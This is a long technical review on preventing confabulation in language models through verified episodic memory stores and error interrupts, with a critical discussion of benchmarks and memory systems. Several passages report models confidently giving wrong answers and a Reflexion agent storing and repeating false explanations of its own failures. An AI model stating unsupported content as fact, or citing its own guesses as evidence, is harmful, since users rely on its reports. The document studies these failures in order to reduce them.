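# Episodic Grounding and Error Interrupts for Preventing Confabulation in Language Models

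## What confabulation is and the two components proposed against it

Confabulation in a language model is output that states invented content as fact, with no signal that the content lacks support. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, gives the example of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. When asked who won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony, it confidently names someone other than the winner, Rod Steiger. Most of the technical literature calls such output "hallucination". "Confabulation" was originally a clinical term for false memories that patients produce without meaning to deceive.

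Two additions to a model might prevent confabulation. Episodic grounding means retrieving verified records of particular events, documents or exchanges and requiring the model to base its answer on them. An error interrupt stops, diverts or withholds output when a signal indicates that the answer lacks support. No established system or research programme uses this pair of names. "Error interrupt" is a descriptive label, and the design combines parts from separate work on agent memory, retrieval, hallucination detection and abstention (declining to answer because support is lacking).

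*Growing Through Experience* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses "episodic grounding" in a different sense, to mean a model's ability to learn from past experience and apply it to physical planning. Zhang, Wang and colleagues collect experience with a tree search and transfer what smaller models have learned into larger ones, so the experience ends up inside the model. Grounding against confabulation keeps the records outside the model, where a person or a program can inspect them.

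### How a model comes to fill a gap

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its input, the context window, is limited in length and holds the user's question, any documents supplied with it and whatever the model has already written. The text passes through a stack of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers, called internal activations, for every token. Qwen3-1.7B has 28 layers, and each list contains 2,048 numbers. It uses the final layer's list for the last token to compute a probability for each of the roughly 152,000 tokens in its vocabulary. The program running the model picks one of these tokens, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

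This loop has no step that looks up a fact and detects when it is missing. What the model learned in training is spread across its weights, the fixed numbers that govern the computation, and the loop produces a next token whether or not those weights contain the 1968 winner. After "the award went to", the likely continuation is a name. The model produces "I don't know" only where training or the prompt has made that sequence of tokens likely, and tests that reward guessing make it less likely.

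Kazei's figures show that a model's refusals can be only loosely related to whether it knows the answer. On 784 factual questions, Qwen3-1.7B gave 235 correct answers, 402 wrong ones and 147 refusals. All the refusals were on questions about events after the end of the training data, and nearly all of those questions named a year. On the 296 questions about earlier events, the model gave 156 wrong answers and never refused. The question set explains part of this contrast, since 330 of the later questions came from files written to elicit refusals. Even so, the model was responding more to a cue in the question than to a gap in what it had learned. Token probabilities were also a weak sign of whether an answer was correct, averaging about 0.90 per token for correct answers and 0.86 for the rest, with heavy overlap.

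The activations do carry some trace of familiarity. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) describes internal features in another small model, Gemma 2 2B, that respond to known and unknown names. When the experimenters strengthened the "unknown" feature, the model refused almost every question, including one about a well-known basketball player. Strengthening the "known" feature could induce a hallucination. These features affect behaviour, but a model can recognise a name without having the fact that someone asks about.

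### Error, unfaithfulness and lying

Researchers have used "hallucination" for many kinds of failure. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) audited 91 papers with the word in their titles and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Many of the others grouped admissions of uncertainty with fabrications.

An answer is faithful if it agrees with the records supplied, whether or not those records are true, and factually correct if it agrees with the world. If a record says a contract was signed on 3 March but the parties signed it on 4 March, the answer "3 March" is faithful but factually wrong, and the correct date would be an unfaithful answer. Making a model keep to its records improves only faithfulness, so factual correctness then depends on somebody having checked the records.

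*Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* (de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that repeats a falsehood from its training data as misinformed, and does not count this as confabulation. The two are hard to tell apart from the model's output.

The clinical literature emphasizes that people who confabulate, unlike liars, do not intend to deceive. *Stranger than Fiction* describes Henry, a patient with frontal brain damage who correctly reports that he is married with four children. Asked how long he has been married, he says four months, though it has been thirty years. Asked how he could have four children after four months of marriage, he says they are adopted, which is also false. He believes everything he says. StatPearls, a clinical reference work, notes that confabulation is nicknamed "honest lying".

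*Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning* argues that a confabulation does not have to be false, since the same process can happen to produce a true statement. Kazei counts only wrong answers as confabulations. The broader view is better for a system that has to be relied on, because a guess that happens to be right has no more support than a wrong one, and the next guess may be wrong.

Kim and colleagues use "confabulation" even more narrowly, for a confident error that no change of wording, instructions or sampling settings will correct. If any such change brings out the right answer, they call the error a semantic illusion. The name comes from a well-known trick question: people who know that Noah built the ark will answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took aboard. The definition at the start of this section covers both kinds of error.

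They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, two open models of modest size, on trivia and short factual questions. Among the questions that the models first got wrong, 36% were confabulations in the narrow sense and 62% were semantic illusions. When the prompt invited the models to say "I don't know" if uncertain, confabulations fell to 4% and expressed uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%. The labelling rule exaggerates this improvement, because a question that the model never answers correctly counts as "uncertain" if the model voices doubt under any one of the conditions tried. The figures therefore show that the models could be brought to admit ignorance on most questions in the narrow class, but not how reliably they would do so in use. Only methods that brought in external knowledge corrected a meaningful share of that class, about 20%.

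### The clinical accounts

Korsakoff described confabulation in amnesic patients more than a century ago. In 1901 Bonhoeffer distinguished a spontaneous form from a "confabulation of embarrassment" that covers a gap in memory, and Kopelman later introduced the usual terms, spontaneous and provoked. *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation* traces this history. Some patients act on their confabulations. *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* (Schnider, 2013) describes a retired psychiatrist, hospitalized after a ruptured aneurysm, who was convinced that she worked at the hospital and kept leaving her therapy sessions to see patients.

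The evidence does not fit well with the obvious explanation of confabulation, that patients invent things to fill gaps in their memory. According to *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness*, confabulating patients do not confabulate when asked what they did on 13 March 1985 or who was president of Mexico in 1975, questions a healthy person would also answer with "I don't know". Schnider allows that gap-filling accounts for some of the false answers patients give in conversation, but he found no association between gap-filling and the confabulations that patients act on.

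In another family of accounts, confabulation occurs when retrieval brings up the wrong memory and a check that should reject it fails. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* links confabulation to damage in the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. This link led to the idea that the region directs the search through memory. De Boer and colleagues describe the check as an "editor" that compares what is retrieved with earlier memories, what the person has already said and the task at hand.

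*Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury* reports a clinical trial in which patients improved too quickly, in the investigators' view, for the treatment to have restored anything destroyed. The process that checks memories may therefore survive the injury but fail to start. The investigators suggest that competing memories normally produce doubt, which triggers the check, but that in these patients the memories don't compete, so the patients feel sure and verify nothing.

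Schnider proposes an earlier and more specific check. On his account, the posterior medial orbitofrontal cortex, on the underside of the frontal lobes, sorts memories as they surface by whether they relate to present reality. In his test, subjects view a long series of pictures and point out any that repeat, then do the same with a second run of the same pictures. Every picture is now familiar, so they have to sense whether it has already appeared in the current run. Healthy people do this without effort, but patients who confuse memories with present reality report more and more repetitions that have not happened. Recordings from healthy brains show that the response to familiar pictures that have not yet appeared in the current run differs from the response to other pictures after 200–300 milliseconds, before conscious recognition.

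Schnider proposes that such a filter relies on extinction, the capacity to learn when an expected outcome does not occur. The psychiatrist went on expecting patients even though none appeared. In one experiment, amnesic patients had to predict which of two faces would carry a target. Those who confused reality learned the association as well as the others, but had much more trouble switching to the other face after the target failed to appear, and this difficulty correlated closely with their disorientation. In the conference abstract *Memory consolidation*, Schnider describes the missing ability as integrating "negative prediction errors" into behaviour.

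He uses the filter to explain only confabulation that arises from confusing reality. Only a fairly small proportion of patients who confabulate in conversation fail his test. The test also seems to predict poorly when researchers select patients by a single disease.

### Where the analogy stops

Of the two proposed components, the store addresses the fault in retrieval and the interrupt addresses the fault in checking. This is a handy way to divide the work but a weak account of what goes on inside a language model, and de Boer and colleagues place the resemblance mainly in observable behaviour.

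A patient who confabulates has lost access to past experiences or the means of sorting them, whereas a language model never had a record of learning a fact. Training changes the model's weights without recording which document taught it something, when, or how reliable that document was. The episodic store therefore adds a kind of memory that the model never had. Even systems with a memory attached tend to lack this kind. *REMem* (Shu, Jonnalagedda and colleagues, 2026) observes that the memory of language agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps) remains mainly semantic, meaning general knowledge detached from the time and place of any experience.

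The clinical evidence on gap-filling also weakens the comparison. Patients do not invent an answer when asked about the president of Mexico in 1975, whereas Qwen3-1.7B never declined to answer obscure questions about the period before its cutoff. Schnider's filter also checks whether a memory belongs to the present, while an error interrupt has to check whether a claim has support. The part of his theory that does carry over is that failing to find an expected record is a usable signal, provided that the system is built to respond to it.

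Models are also unreliable about where their material came from, even within one conversation. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, gave six open models pairs of words, some complete and some for the model to finish, and asked which second words had come from the user. When asked immediately, the models identified their own words every time. After a block of other pairs, and without feedback, they correctly attributed 76% of the user's words but only 38% of their own, and guessing would give 50%. Part of this may be a bias towards answering "the user". Either way, a builder has to keep provenance (where a record came from and who or what produced it) in the store, because the model cannot be trusted to reconstruct it.

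*The Character of Confabulation* (2026) applies Kopelman's clinical distinction between spontaneous and provoked confabulation to 200 answers to trivia questions from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that can write out its reasoning before it answers. It turns his clinical features into three measurements: how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens (for confidence of delivery), how much the answer elaborates, and how far the model's stated confidence differs from its actual confidence. With reasoning switched off, the model refused 69% of the time and got 3% right. With reasoning on, it attempted every question, got 17% right and confabulated 66% of its answers (29% in the "spontaneous" style and 37% in the "provoked" style).

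The shift from refusing to inventing matters because it would look like an improvement if judged by accuracy alone. The clinical labels are less well supported, because spontaneous confabulation in patients occurs without a prompting question. Every answer here followed a question, so the measurements can only identify a confident and elaborate style. The evidence comes from one very small model on one set of questions, and the check against human judgement (a kappa of 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) used 50 labelled examples.

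### The two components in order

*Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) gives the main argument for putting the check outside the model, even though it would be simpler to instruct the model to admit ignorance. The paper attributes hallucination to letting a weakly supported continuation pass as an answer. It argues that the model's assessment of itself is part of what has failed, so an instruction that relies on that assessment will be unreliable. The confabulating patients who feel no doubt are in much the same position. This is a reason to build an external check, but experiments are needed to determine whether such checks work.

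Put together, the system runs in seven steps. Take an assistant that someone asks for the delivery date a supplier agreed to.

1. It records the supplier's email as an episodic record, with the time, the source and a note of whether anyone has verified it.
2. It verifies the record against the original message or a second source. Agents that store their own false conclusions can go on acting on them, as Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026), in *Honest Lying*, found.
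3. When the question arrives, it retrieves the records that seem to bear on it.
4. It judges sufficiency, which is whether those records contain enough to answer. An email that mentions the order and gives no date is relevant but insufficient.
5. The model writes an answer from the records.
6. A detector looks for missing support. It may be a probe (a small classifier that reads the activations), a measure of agreement between several sampled answers, a second model that checks the claims, or a plain software error such as a failed search.
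7. If the signal crosses a set threshold, the system acts: it retrieves again, corrects or retracts the statement, or abstains in whole or in part.

The first five steps make up episodic grounding and the last two make up the error interrupt, although insufficient records at step 4 can trigger an interrupt before the model writes anything. An interrupt at the end, which releases or blocks the finished answer, is called a gate. Any interrupt will sometimes fire on a statement that the records support. Each false alarm that ends in abstention lowers coverage, the share of questions the system answers. Abstaining on every question would prevent all confabulation but reduce coverage to zero.

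## Building the store: what to record and how to verify it

An episodic record describes one event, with its time, context and source. An example is "On 2 October the supplier's sales office wrote that order 4471 would arrive on 21 October", which anyone with access to the mailbox can check. "The supplier delivers on Wednesdays" is not episodic, even if it is true, because it is no longer linked to the occasion when someone learned it.

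*Position* (Pink, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists five properties that distinguish episodic memory from other kinds. It lasts, it supports explicit reasoning, it can form after a single exposure, its content is specific to one occurrence, and that content is tied to the occurrence's context, such as when, where and why it happened. Semantic memory has only the first two properties. A model's context window can hold a specific event along with its context, but only temporarily. Ordinary retrieval systems, which cut documents into chunks and search them, keep the text but usually store little about the circumstances it came from.

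None of the five properties requires a memory to be true. A detailed, dated account of a meeting that never took place could have all of them, so a store meant to prevent confabulation also needs a source and a verification status for each record. Pink and colleagues also propose periodically merging stored episodes into the model's weights, to save space and let the model generalize. Merging cannot replace the store, because the weights don't record where each memory came from.

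They leave open how to divide continuous experience into episodes. Emails are already separate, but a long conversation has to be split up. A misplaced boundary could put a proposed date in one record and the reply, "Yes, that works for us", in the next.

### What a record contains

An invented record of the supplier's email might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | The supplier agrees to deliver order 4471 on 21 October 2026 |
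| Original words | "We can have order 4471 with you on 21 October." |
| Time of the event | 2 October 2026, 09:14 |
| Time of recording | 5 October 2026, 08:30 |
| Context | Reply to the buyer's request for an earlier date |
| Source | Message 8812 in the purchasing mailbox, from the supplier's sales office |
| Produced by | A program copied the original words; a model wrote the event line |
| Verification | The wording matches the message; no second source confirms the date |
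| Validity | Current since 2 October 2026 |
| Replaces | Record 311, which gave 28 October |
| Relied on by | The booking of an unloading crew for 21 October |

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, proposes a similar format with eight fields. Each record contains the content, its time, its provenance and its type (evidence, preference, policy, skill or commitment). It also specifies what authority allows it to influence an action, which users and tasks it applies to, and whether it can be revised, and it links to the decisions it influenced. Most memory systems represent only the content explicitly. An assistant that only answers questions could omit some of these fields, but if it discards provenance when it writes a record, no later step can reliably restore it.

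### Transcripts, facts, summaries and event accounts

The simplest store keeps raw transcripts. These preserve the exact wording and the speaker, but the system must interpret them when someone asks a question. "He agreed to tomorrow" means little without the surrounding conversation, and a transcript may contain both an old date and its correction without linking them. Transcripts also preserve anything the assistant made up.

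Many memory systems instead have a model reduce each conversation to short facts. *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (2026) includes a prompt that asks for every meaningful detail and warns that "missing a fact means it's lost forever". The prompt in *PSD* (2026), by contrast, limits the model to five facts per segment of conversation, preferably three or four, and forbids it to copy text directly. Short facts are easy to search, but *Rethinking How to Remember* (2026) found that they lost 14.5% more information than the original dialogue, measured by how many of the tokens in the reference answers remained in the store. This measure may penalize accurate paraphrases. A ban on copying also makes verification harder, because a program can no longer check the record by matching its text to the source.

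Summaries tend to lose qualifiers. In an example from *Fidelity Before Structure* (2026), a user tells a coding assistant to "use type hints everywhere". The summary records that the user prefers a consistent style with type hints, but omits "everywhere". A different pipeline kept the word by extracting the instruction along with a verbatim quotation. The paper acknowledges that this was an easy case for extraction because the user stated the instruction once, in a single sentence.

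A structured event account is meant to record who did what, where and when. *Beyond Fact Retrieval* (Rajesh, Holur and colleagues, 2025) presents the Generative Semantic Workspace, which builds such accounts in two stages. The Operator reads a passage and extracts the people involved, their roles and states, their actions, and the time and place. The Reconciler then merges these details into a running account of everything read so far. In one example, a narrator visits the Metropolitan Museum of Art, notices that the date is 22 September 2026, and later hears Carter Stewart explain statistical analysis. The workspace links the museum and the date to Stewart as well, so that they can be retrieved when someone asks where he has presented.

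Rajesh and colleagues tested the workspace on a synthetic book of 200 chapters with 686 questions. Its overall F1 score, which combines the completeness of the answers with their precision, was 0.85, compared with 0.77 for ordinary retrieval of text chunks. The advantage came mainly from questions that required several events. When six or more events matched, the workspace recovered 82% of the correct items, compared with 62% for chunk retrieval. When only one matched, the F1 scores were almost equal, at 0.74 and 0.73. On the 180 questions that no event in the book matched, where any specific answer would be a fabrication, the workspace scored 0.98 and chunk retrieval 0.91. The workspace also passed less than half as much text to the answering model. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, built the accounts. The chapters came from templates of date, place, person and content, which closely resemble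 the structure the workspace extracts and are tidier than real correspondence.

Event accounts lose the original wording and any details the structure has no place for. They can also add claims that the source doesn't make. Rajesh and colleagues illustrate roles with a sentence in which officers apprehend a man named Jonathan Miller after a reported robbery. They discuss the role "criminal" for him, although the sentence doesn't say he committed the robbery. Even Stewart's date and place are inferences, though good ones. A record should therefore mark which fields a model inferred.

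The store can keep both summaries and the original text. In one of the designs that *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* (2026) compares, a model summarizes each stretch of conversation, listing the main events, people, time cues and conflicts. The summary helps the search, but each retrieved item still contains the original text. In another design, up to six extracted facts replace the original in the search index. The first design suits episodic grounding better because an error in the summary can misdirect a search but leaves the original text intact.

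### What "verified" can mean

When a record copies a passage from a source, a program can compare the two character by character. This check takes little compute and is nearly certain, but it shows only that the source's supplier wrote the passage, not whether to believe the supplier. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) makes a related distinction between what an agent observed first-hand and what an untrusted agent reported to it.

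A tool result can provide a second source. If the carrier's booking system also shows 21 October, the date has better support, unless someone copied it there from the same email. The result shows only what the system recorded at the time of the query, and the booking may change an hour later.

A person can also confirm a record, provided the system asks a specific question and stores the reply. A user who doesn't correct a false statement in conversation has not confirmed it.

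Some records have no support beyond the model's own assertion, such as an inference that the supplier is usually late or an explanation of why a task failed. Asking the same model whether it is sure adds little. Unless the store labels these assertions as the model's own, the model may later retrieve its own guess and cite it as evidence. A program has to attach the label when it writes the record, because the models that Ranjan and colleagues tested often failed to identify their own earlier text. The label should apply to each statement, since one record can contain both a quotation and an inference.

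Ding and colleagues recommend quarantining new records until their authority and provenance have been checked. Few systems do this. Of the works they surveyed, 200 dealt with writing records and 87 with validating them, mostly by filtering at retrieval. A model's assertions could stay in quarantine as leads to investigate. For example, "The supplier is usually late" might prompt a search of past deliveries, but the model could not use it to support an answer until the search confirmed it.

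### When an agent records its own explanations

Dixit and colleagues studied Reflexion, an agent design that routinely stores unverified assertions. After a failed attempt, the agent writes an explanation of what went wrong and reads it before trying again. They analysed existing logs from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, in which GPT-3.5 Turbo had up to 15 attempts at each of 134 tasks. The simulator restated the correct task before every attempt.

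Fifty of the tasks led to at least one stored reflection. In 16 of these, at least half of the reflections after the first were near copies of earlier ones. Dixit and colleagues call such memory "frozen". None of the 121 reflections in these 16 tasks named the object the agent was supposed to handle. In one task, the agent was supposed to put a cool mug in the coffee machine, but all 14 reflections were about a tomato and a microwave.

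To see whether the reflections caused the failures, they reran the 16 tasks and wiped the memory before each attempt. The agent then solved two tasks on the first attempt that had taken seven and eight attempts with memory. It did not solve the other 14 within the ten-attempt limit. The memory therefore seems to have done harm in two cases, which is suggestive but limited evidence that the reflections caused the failures.

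Their main remedy replaces the agent's diagnosis with evidence from the log. A program finds actions that the simulator answered with "Nothing happens" and actions that the agent repeated in a loop, then lists them in the prompt for the next reflection. With this change, 134 of 156 reflections (86%) named the right object, and the average rate of near-copying fell from 0.64 to 0.10. The agent solved 3 of the 16 tasks, compared with 2 without any memory. In the additional task, the agent had been following a search plan from a different room layout, and the reported failure led it to look for another lamp.

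The rise to 86% probably overstates the effect of the extracted failures, because the new prompt also restated the task and told the model to name exact objects. The definition of confabulation is also crude. It covers any reflection that omits the target object, so it would include a correct remark about a closed door and miss a false diagnosis that mentions the target. Without the remedy, GPT-4o mini, a later model, named the right object in all 142 of its reflections but solved only two tasks.

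The original runs are also a problematic baseline. The paper lists between 2 and 14 attempts at each of the 16 tasks, yet counts none of the tasks as solved. Those counts are also hard to reconcile with its conclusion that 14 of the tasks were beyond the model's ability. The comparison between extraction and no memory avoids this problem, but the two results differ by only one task. Both models are old by the standards of 2026, and newer ones may make different errors.

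Dixit and colleagues suspect that bare pass-or-fail feedback encourages invented explanations. In HumanEval, a set of programming problems where unit tests identify the exact failure, memory froze in 4 of 23 cases (17%). In WebShop, a shopping simulation with pass-or-fail feedback, it froze in 55 of 67 (82%). The tasks differ in many other respects, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of feedback. When Dixit and colleagues gave the agent the failing test directly for the four frozen programming problems, it solved one it had previously failed and failed one it had previously solved.

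The store should record what the environment returned. For example, a program can verify the episodic record "The simulator replied 'Nothing happens' when the agent tried to put the mug in the machine." The store can keep the agent's explanation of the reply alongside this record, labelled as an assertion.

### Errors in writing and updating

A memory system can introduce errors while recording what a user says, even without reflecting on its own behaviour. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu et al., 2025) tests extraction, updating and question answering separately, so that researchers can trace a wrong answer to the stage that caused it. The benchmark simulates long conversations between 20 invented users and an assistant, with 14,948 labelled memories and 3,467 questions. The assistant sometimes makes a false statement that the user neither confirms nor corrects, and the memory system should not store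 it. Human reviewers checked 700 of the sessions and judged 95.7% of the labelled items correct.

The table gives percentages for the shorter version of the test, which averages about 160,000 tokens per user. GPT-4o wrote and scored the answers.

| System | Labelled memories captured | Stored memories judged accurate | Planted falsehoods kept out | Updates correct | Updates missed | Answers correct | Answers wrong |
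|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 43 | 61 | 57 | 26 | 74 | 53 | 19 |
| Mem0-Graph | 43 | 62 | 56 | 25 | 75 | 55 | 19 |
| Memobase | 15 | 32 | 81 | 5 | 94 | 35 | 30 |
| MemOS | 74 | 60 | 45 | 62 | 37 | 67 | 15 |
| Supermemory | 42 | 61 | 52 | 16 | 82 | 54 | 22 |
| Zep | – | – | – | 47 | 52 | 55 | 22 |

The blanks appear because Zep offers no way to list what it extracted from a session. In the final two columns, the remaining questions are those a system left unanswered because a memory was missing.

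No system's stored memories were more than 62% accurate. MemOS captured the most real information but also stored 55% of the planted falsehoods. Memobase excluded most of the falsehoods but also missed most of the real information. In one of the paper's examples, the assistant says that the user's friends Linda and Mark were supportive, the user replies by thanking Linda and Joseph, and the system stores the false detail about Mark. A provenance field that separated the user's words from the assistant's would have exposed the error.

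Fewer than 2% of the required updates introduced wrong information, but this is weak evidence of reliability because few updates took place. A system cannot update a fact it never extracted. On the longer version, with about a million tokens per user and much irrelevant conversation, Mem0 captured only 3% of the labelled memories and completed 1% of the updates. MemOS captured 82% of the memories but kept out only 29% of the planted falsehoods.

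Several people who worked on HaluMem also developed MemOS, which scored highest on most measures, so MemOS's lead needs independent confirmation. Wrong answers can also arise after the writing stage, because a model can fail to use a correct record. The low accuracy of the stored memories is still a problem in itself, because any system that treats them as verified will ground its answers in errors.

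### Stale and contradictory records

A record that was accurate when written can later become misleading. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests how models handle this with 400 scenarios in which new evidence makes an earlier memory obsolete. It checks whether a model notices that the memory is out of date, rejects a question that assumes the old state of affairs, and acts on the new one without a reminder. Models often accepted outdated assumptions built into a question. They also had trouble recognizing that one change should invalidate related memories.

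Suppose the supplier writes again to move the delivery to 28 October. The store should mark the earlier record as replaced but keep it, because someone may later ask what date the supplier first agreed to. Many systems overwrite the earlier record instead. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) reports that Mem0 loses provenance when it updates a fact and that Memobase deletes its sources, though this comparison comes from the developers of a rival system.

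Two records can also conflict without either replacing the other, as when an invoice and an email from the same day give different dates. The prompt in *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* lets a model add a new fact, update an old one or do nothing, but not mark a conflict as unresolved. If the model chooses "update", the store keeps only one date and no record of the conflict. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey that treats memories as evidence, includes conflict status among the things a record should preserve. The store should keep both dates and link them until a tool or a person resolves the conflict.

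Moving the delivery also makes the unloading crew's booking for 21 October wrong, although no new message mentions the booking. To handle such cases, *PACMI* (2026) stores links between records that depend on one another. When new evidence arrives, the method finds the records that the evidence directly replaces, follows their links to other records, and assigns each a validity status. It checks that status again at retrieval and keeps the history. *PACMI* describes its benchmark as diagnostic rather than naturalistic, so the approach still needs testing on ordinary data.

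*Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) describes an agent that stores the grounds for each of its verdicts and rechecks a verdict when its grounds may have changed. This method was nearly as safe as rechecking every verdict and used 37% fewer verification calls in the main setting. The saving depends on the writer having recorded the grounds. For example, if nobody recorded that a crew's booking depended on a supplier's date, a change to that date won't prompt the agent to recheck the booking.

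### Weighting records by credibility

Sometimes a system has no verified record to use. A model that describes a video as it arrives must rely on its own descriptions of earlier events, because no person has written any. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of this in *Memory Helps, but Confabulation Misleads*. They gave two models descriptions of eight recent events from the same video and eight events from other videos, then compared the models' descriptions of the next event with human ones. For Vicuna-7B, the larger model, the average similarity was 0.615 without memory and 0.793 when all the descriptions in memory were human-written. When the model's own descriptions replaced the human ones for the recent events, the score fell to 0.656. The smaller model, OPT-2.7B, scored 0.495, 0.655 and 0.503 under the same conditions, so using its own descriptions removed nearly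 all the benefit of memory.

Their method, CAMEO, keeps doubtful descriptions but reduces their influence. It samples several descriptions of an event and measures how much they differ in meaning (their semantic entropy). It looks for where false memories do the most damage by replacing a true description with an irrelevant one and switching off the model's attention heads (the parts that draw information from earlier text) one at a time. In the most influential heads, it then gives less weight to descriptions on which the samples disagreed. Zhang and colleagues report that this improved the descriptions of later events.

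But agreement between samples doesn't always mean a memory is credible. If the model makes the same mistake every time, the samples agree and the false memory keeps its full weight. CAMEO also needs access to the model's internals, which commercial services rarely provide. Its tests used two small, old models.

A text store can apply the same idea more simply by ranking records by verification status, with a tool-confirmed date above a copied claim and a copied claim above a model's inference. This ranking can determine which of two records to consult first, but it cannot turn an unsupported record into evidence. If the only record of a delivery date is the model's own guess, that guess will still rank first.

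## Retrieving a record and judging whether it answers the question

To retrieve records, the system forms a query, matches it against the store by meaning, filters the matches by time, person and source, ranks what is left, and chooses how many records to pass on. None of these steps establishes that the records contain the answer. A similarity search set to return the ten closest records will return ten, even if the closest is useless, so the system has to judge separately whether they answer the question.

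### From a question to a search

"When is that order coming?" makes a poor query because it names neither the order nor the supplier. A model can use the conversation to rewrite it as "agreed delivery date, order 4471". Some questions need several searches in sequence. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks for the specifications of the server used in a project. If the project's documents contain only the server's ID, the system must then search another database for that ID.

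A search can match texts by meaning using an embedding model, which converts each text into a list of numbers and gives similar lists to texts with similar meanings. The search compares the query's list with each record's list, so the query "When will it get here?" can find an email about an "arrival date" even though the two share no words.

A search can compare the query with one text and return another. *LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for the long-term memory of chat assistants, calls the first text the key and the second the value. In one experiment, each value was a single exchange between user and assistant. When the exchange was also the key, the top five results contained 58% of the needed evidence (the recall). Recall fell to 53% when the keys contained only extracted facts, and rose to 64% when they contained both the exchange and the facts. Extracted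 facts therefore work better as an addition to the original text than as a replacement for it, at least for searching.

### Filtering by time, person and source

Suppose the buyer asks on 7 October what the supplier agreed to last week. The dates meant by "last week" depend on when the question is asked, so its embedding has no dependable relation to that of "2 October". Repeated events are also hard to tell apart, because a supplier who confirms a delivery every Friday produces fifty emails a year with nearly identical embeddings, and order 4471 looks much like order 4417. A filter avoids these problems by comparing the stored fields directly.

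Wu and colleagues index each value by the dates of the events it mentions. When a question comes in, a model works out the relevant date range, and the search ignores values outside it. With GPT-4o setting the range, the average relative gain in recall on questions about time was 11.3% when the values were single exchanges and 6.8% when they were whole sessions. The first average depends heavily on one of its four comparisons, in which recall rose from 55% to 72%. In another, recall fell slightly.

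When the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B set the date range, recall was lower than with no filter in seven of eight comparisons. The model often missed references to time or invented date ranges. These errors are dangerous for episodic grounding because they hide the right record and make the store look empty. If a filtered search finds nothing, the system can repeat it without the date range and mark any results as coming from outside the period.

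*ARTEM*, by Tan, Subagdja and Tan, applies separate thresholds to an event's time, place, people and content. The match score for each part is |I ∧ w| / |I|, where I is the query's list of numbers and w is the stored list. The symbol ∧ takes the smaller number at each position, and the bars add up the list. If the query is (0.8, 0.2) and the stored list is (0.6, 0.5), the smaller numbers are 0.6 and 0.2, so the score is 0.8 / 1.0 = 0.8. The thresholds are 1.0 for time, 0.99 for place and people, and 0.98 for content. The memory returns an event only if every part that the question specifies reaches its threshold, so a strong match on content cannot make up for the wrong person.

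This memory can return nothing, which is useful when the event in question never happened. Tan and colleagues tested it on a synthetic book of 200 chapters, using 150 questions that matched no event in the book. The memory alone scored an F1 of 1.00, and the full system, in which a language model writes the answer, scored 0.95. Ordinary retrieval scored between 0.63 and 0.91, depending on which language model wrote the answer.

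On questions with exactly one matching event, however, the memory alone scored 0.55 and the full system 0.68, while ordinary retrieval scored 0.57 to 0.60. Strict thresholds probably suit a synthetic book better than real correspondence, where people describe the same thing in different words. Tan and colleagues acknowledge performance is highly sensitive to the thresholds. They also left 52 of the 600 questions out of the full system's results, mostly ones about several events.

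Their comparison also shows why a high score on questions about absent events means little by itself. OpenAI's o1-mini, given the book in its context window, scored 0.97 when no event matched the question and 0.05 when one did.

Filtering by source prevents the system from using a carrier's estimate, or the model's own earlier guess, in place of the supplier's promise. It also narrows where the system searches. Rashtchian and Juan report that their system answered 90.1% of questions correctly when it had to choose among four document collections, nearly as many as when it had only the right one.

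### Ranking the records and choosing how many to pass on

The best order for retrieved records depends on the question. A system that always favors recent records would fail someone who asks what date the supplier first agreed to. *ARTEM* has three settings, which return all matching events, only the latest, or the matching events in chronological order.

Passing on more records makes it more likely that the right one is included, but it also gives the model more irrelevant text. In the experiment with combined keys, Wu and colleagues found that going from five exchanges to ten raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 66% to 72%. Llama 3.1 8B barely improved, from 56.6% to 57.2%, and across their experiments its performance dropped sharply once the retrieved text exceeded about 3,000 tokens, while GPT-4o kept improving past 20,000. Both models are from 2024, so the figures will differ for newer ones,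 but developers still have to find the right number of records for each answering model.

### LongMemEval and its missing answers

LongMemEval contains 500 questions about long histories of conversations with an assistant. The shorter version has about 115,000 tokens of history per question, and the longer one has about 1.5 million, spread over 500 sessions. Wu and colleagues wrote the evidence for each answer into a few sessions, often as a passing remark, and placed these among unrelated ones. GPT-4o answered 87% of the questions correctly when given only the sessions with the evidence, but 61% when given the whole shorter history in its context window, apparently because it sometimes failed to find the evidence there.

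Kerestecioglu, Robsky and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Inspired Memory Architecture for LLM Agents*, tested whether a more elaborate memory would do better. Their pipeline removes near-duplicates, forgets low-value material and updates memories when it finds contradictions. On the longer version it scored 70.1%, against 71.2% for raw retrieval, which fetched the ten most similar stored messages. The 95% confidence intervals, 66.0–74.2% and 67.2–75.0%, largely overlap. Wu and colleagues' best pipeline had reached 72.0% two years earlier.

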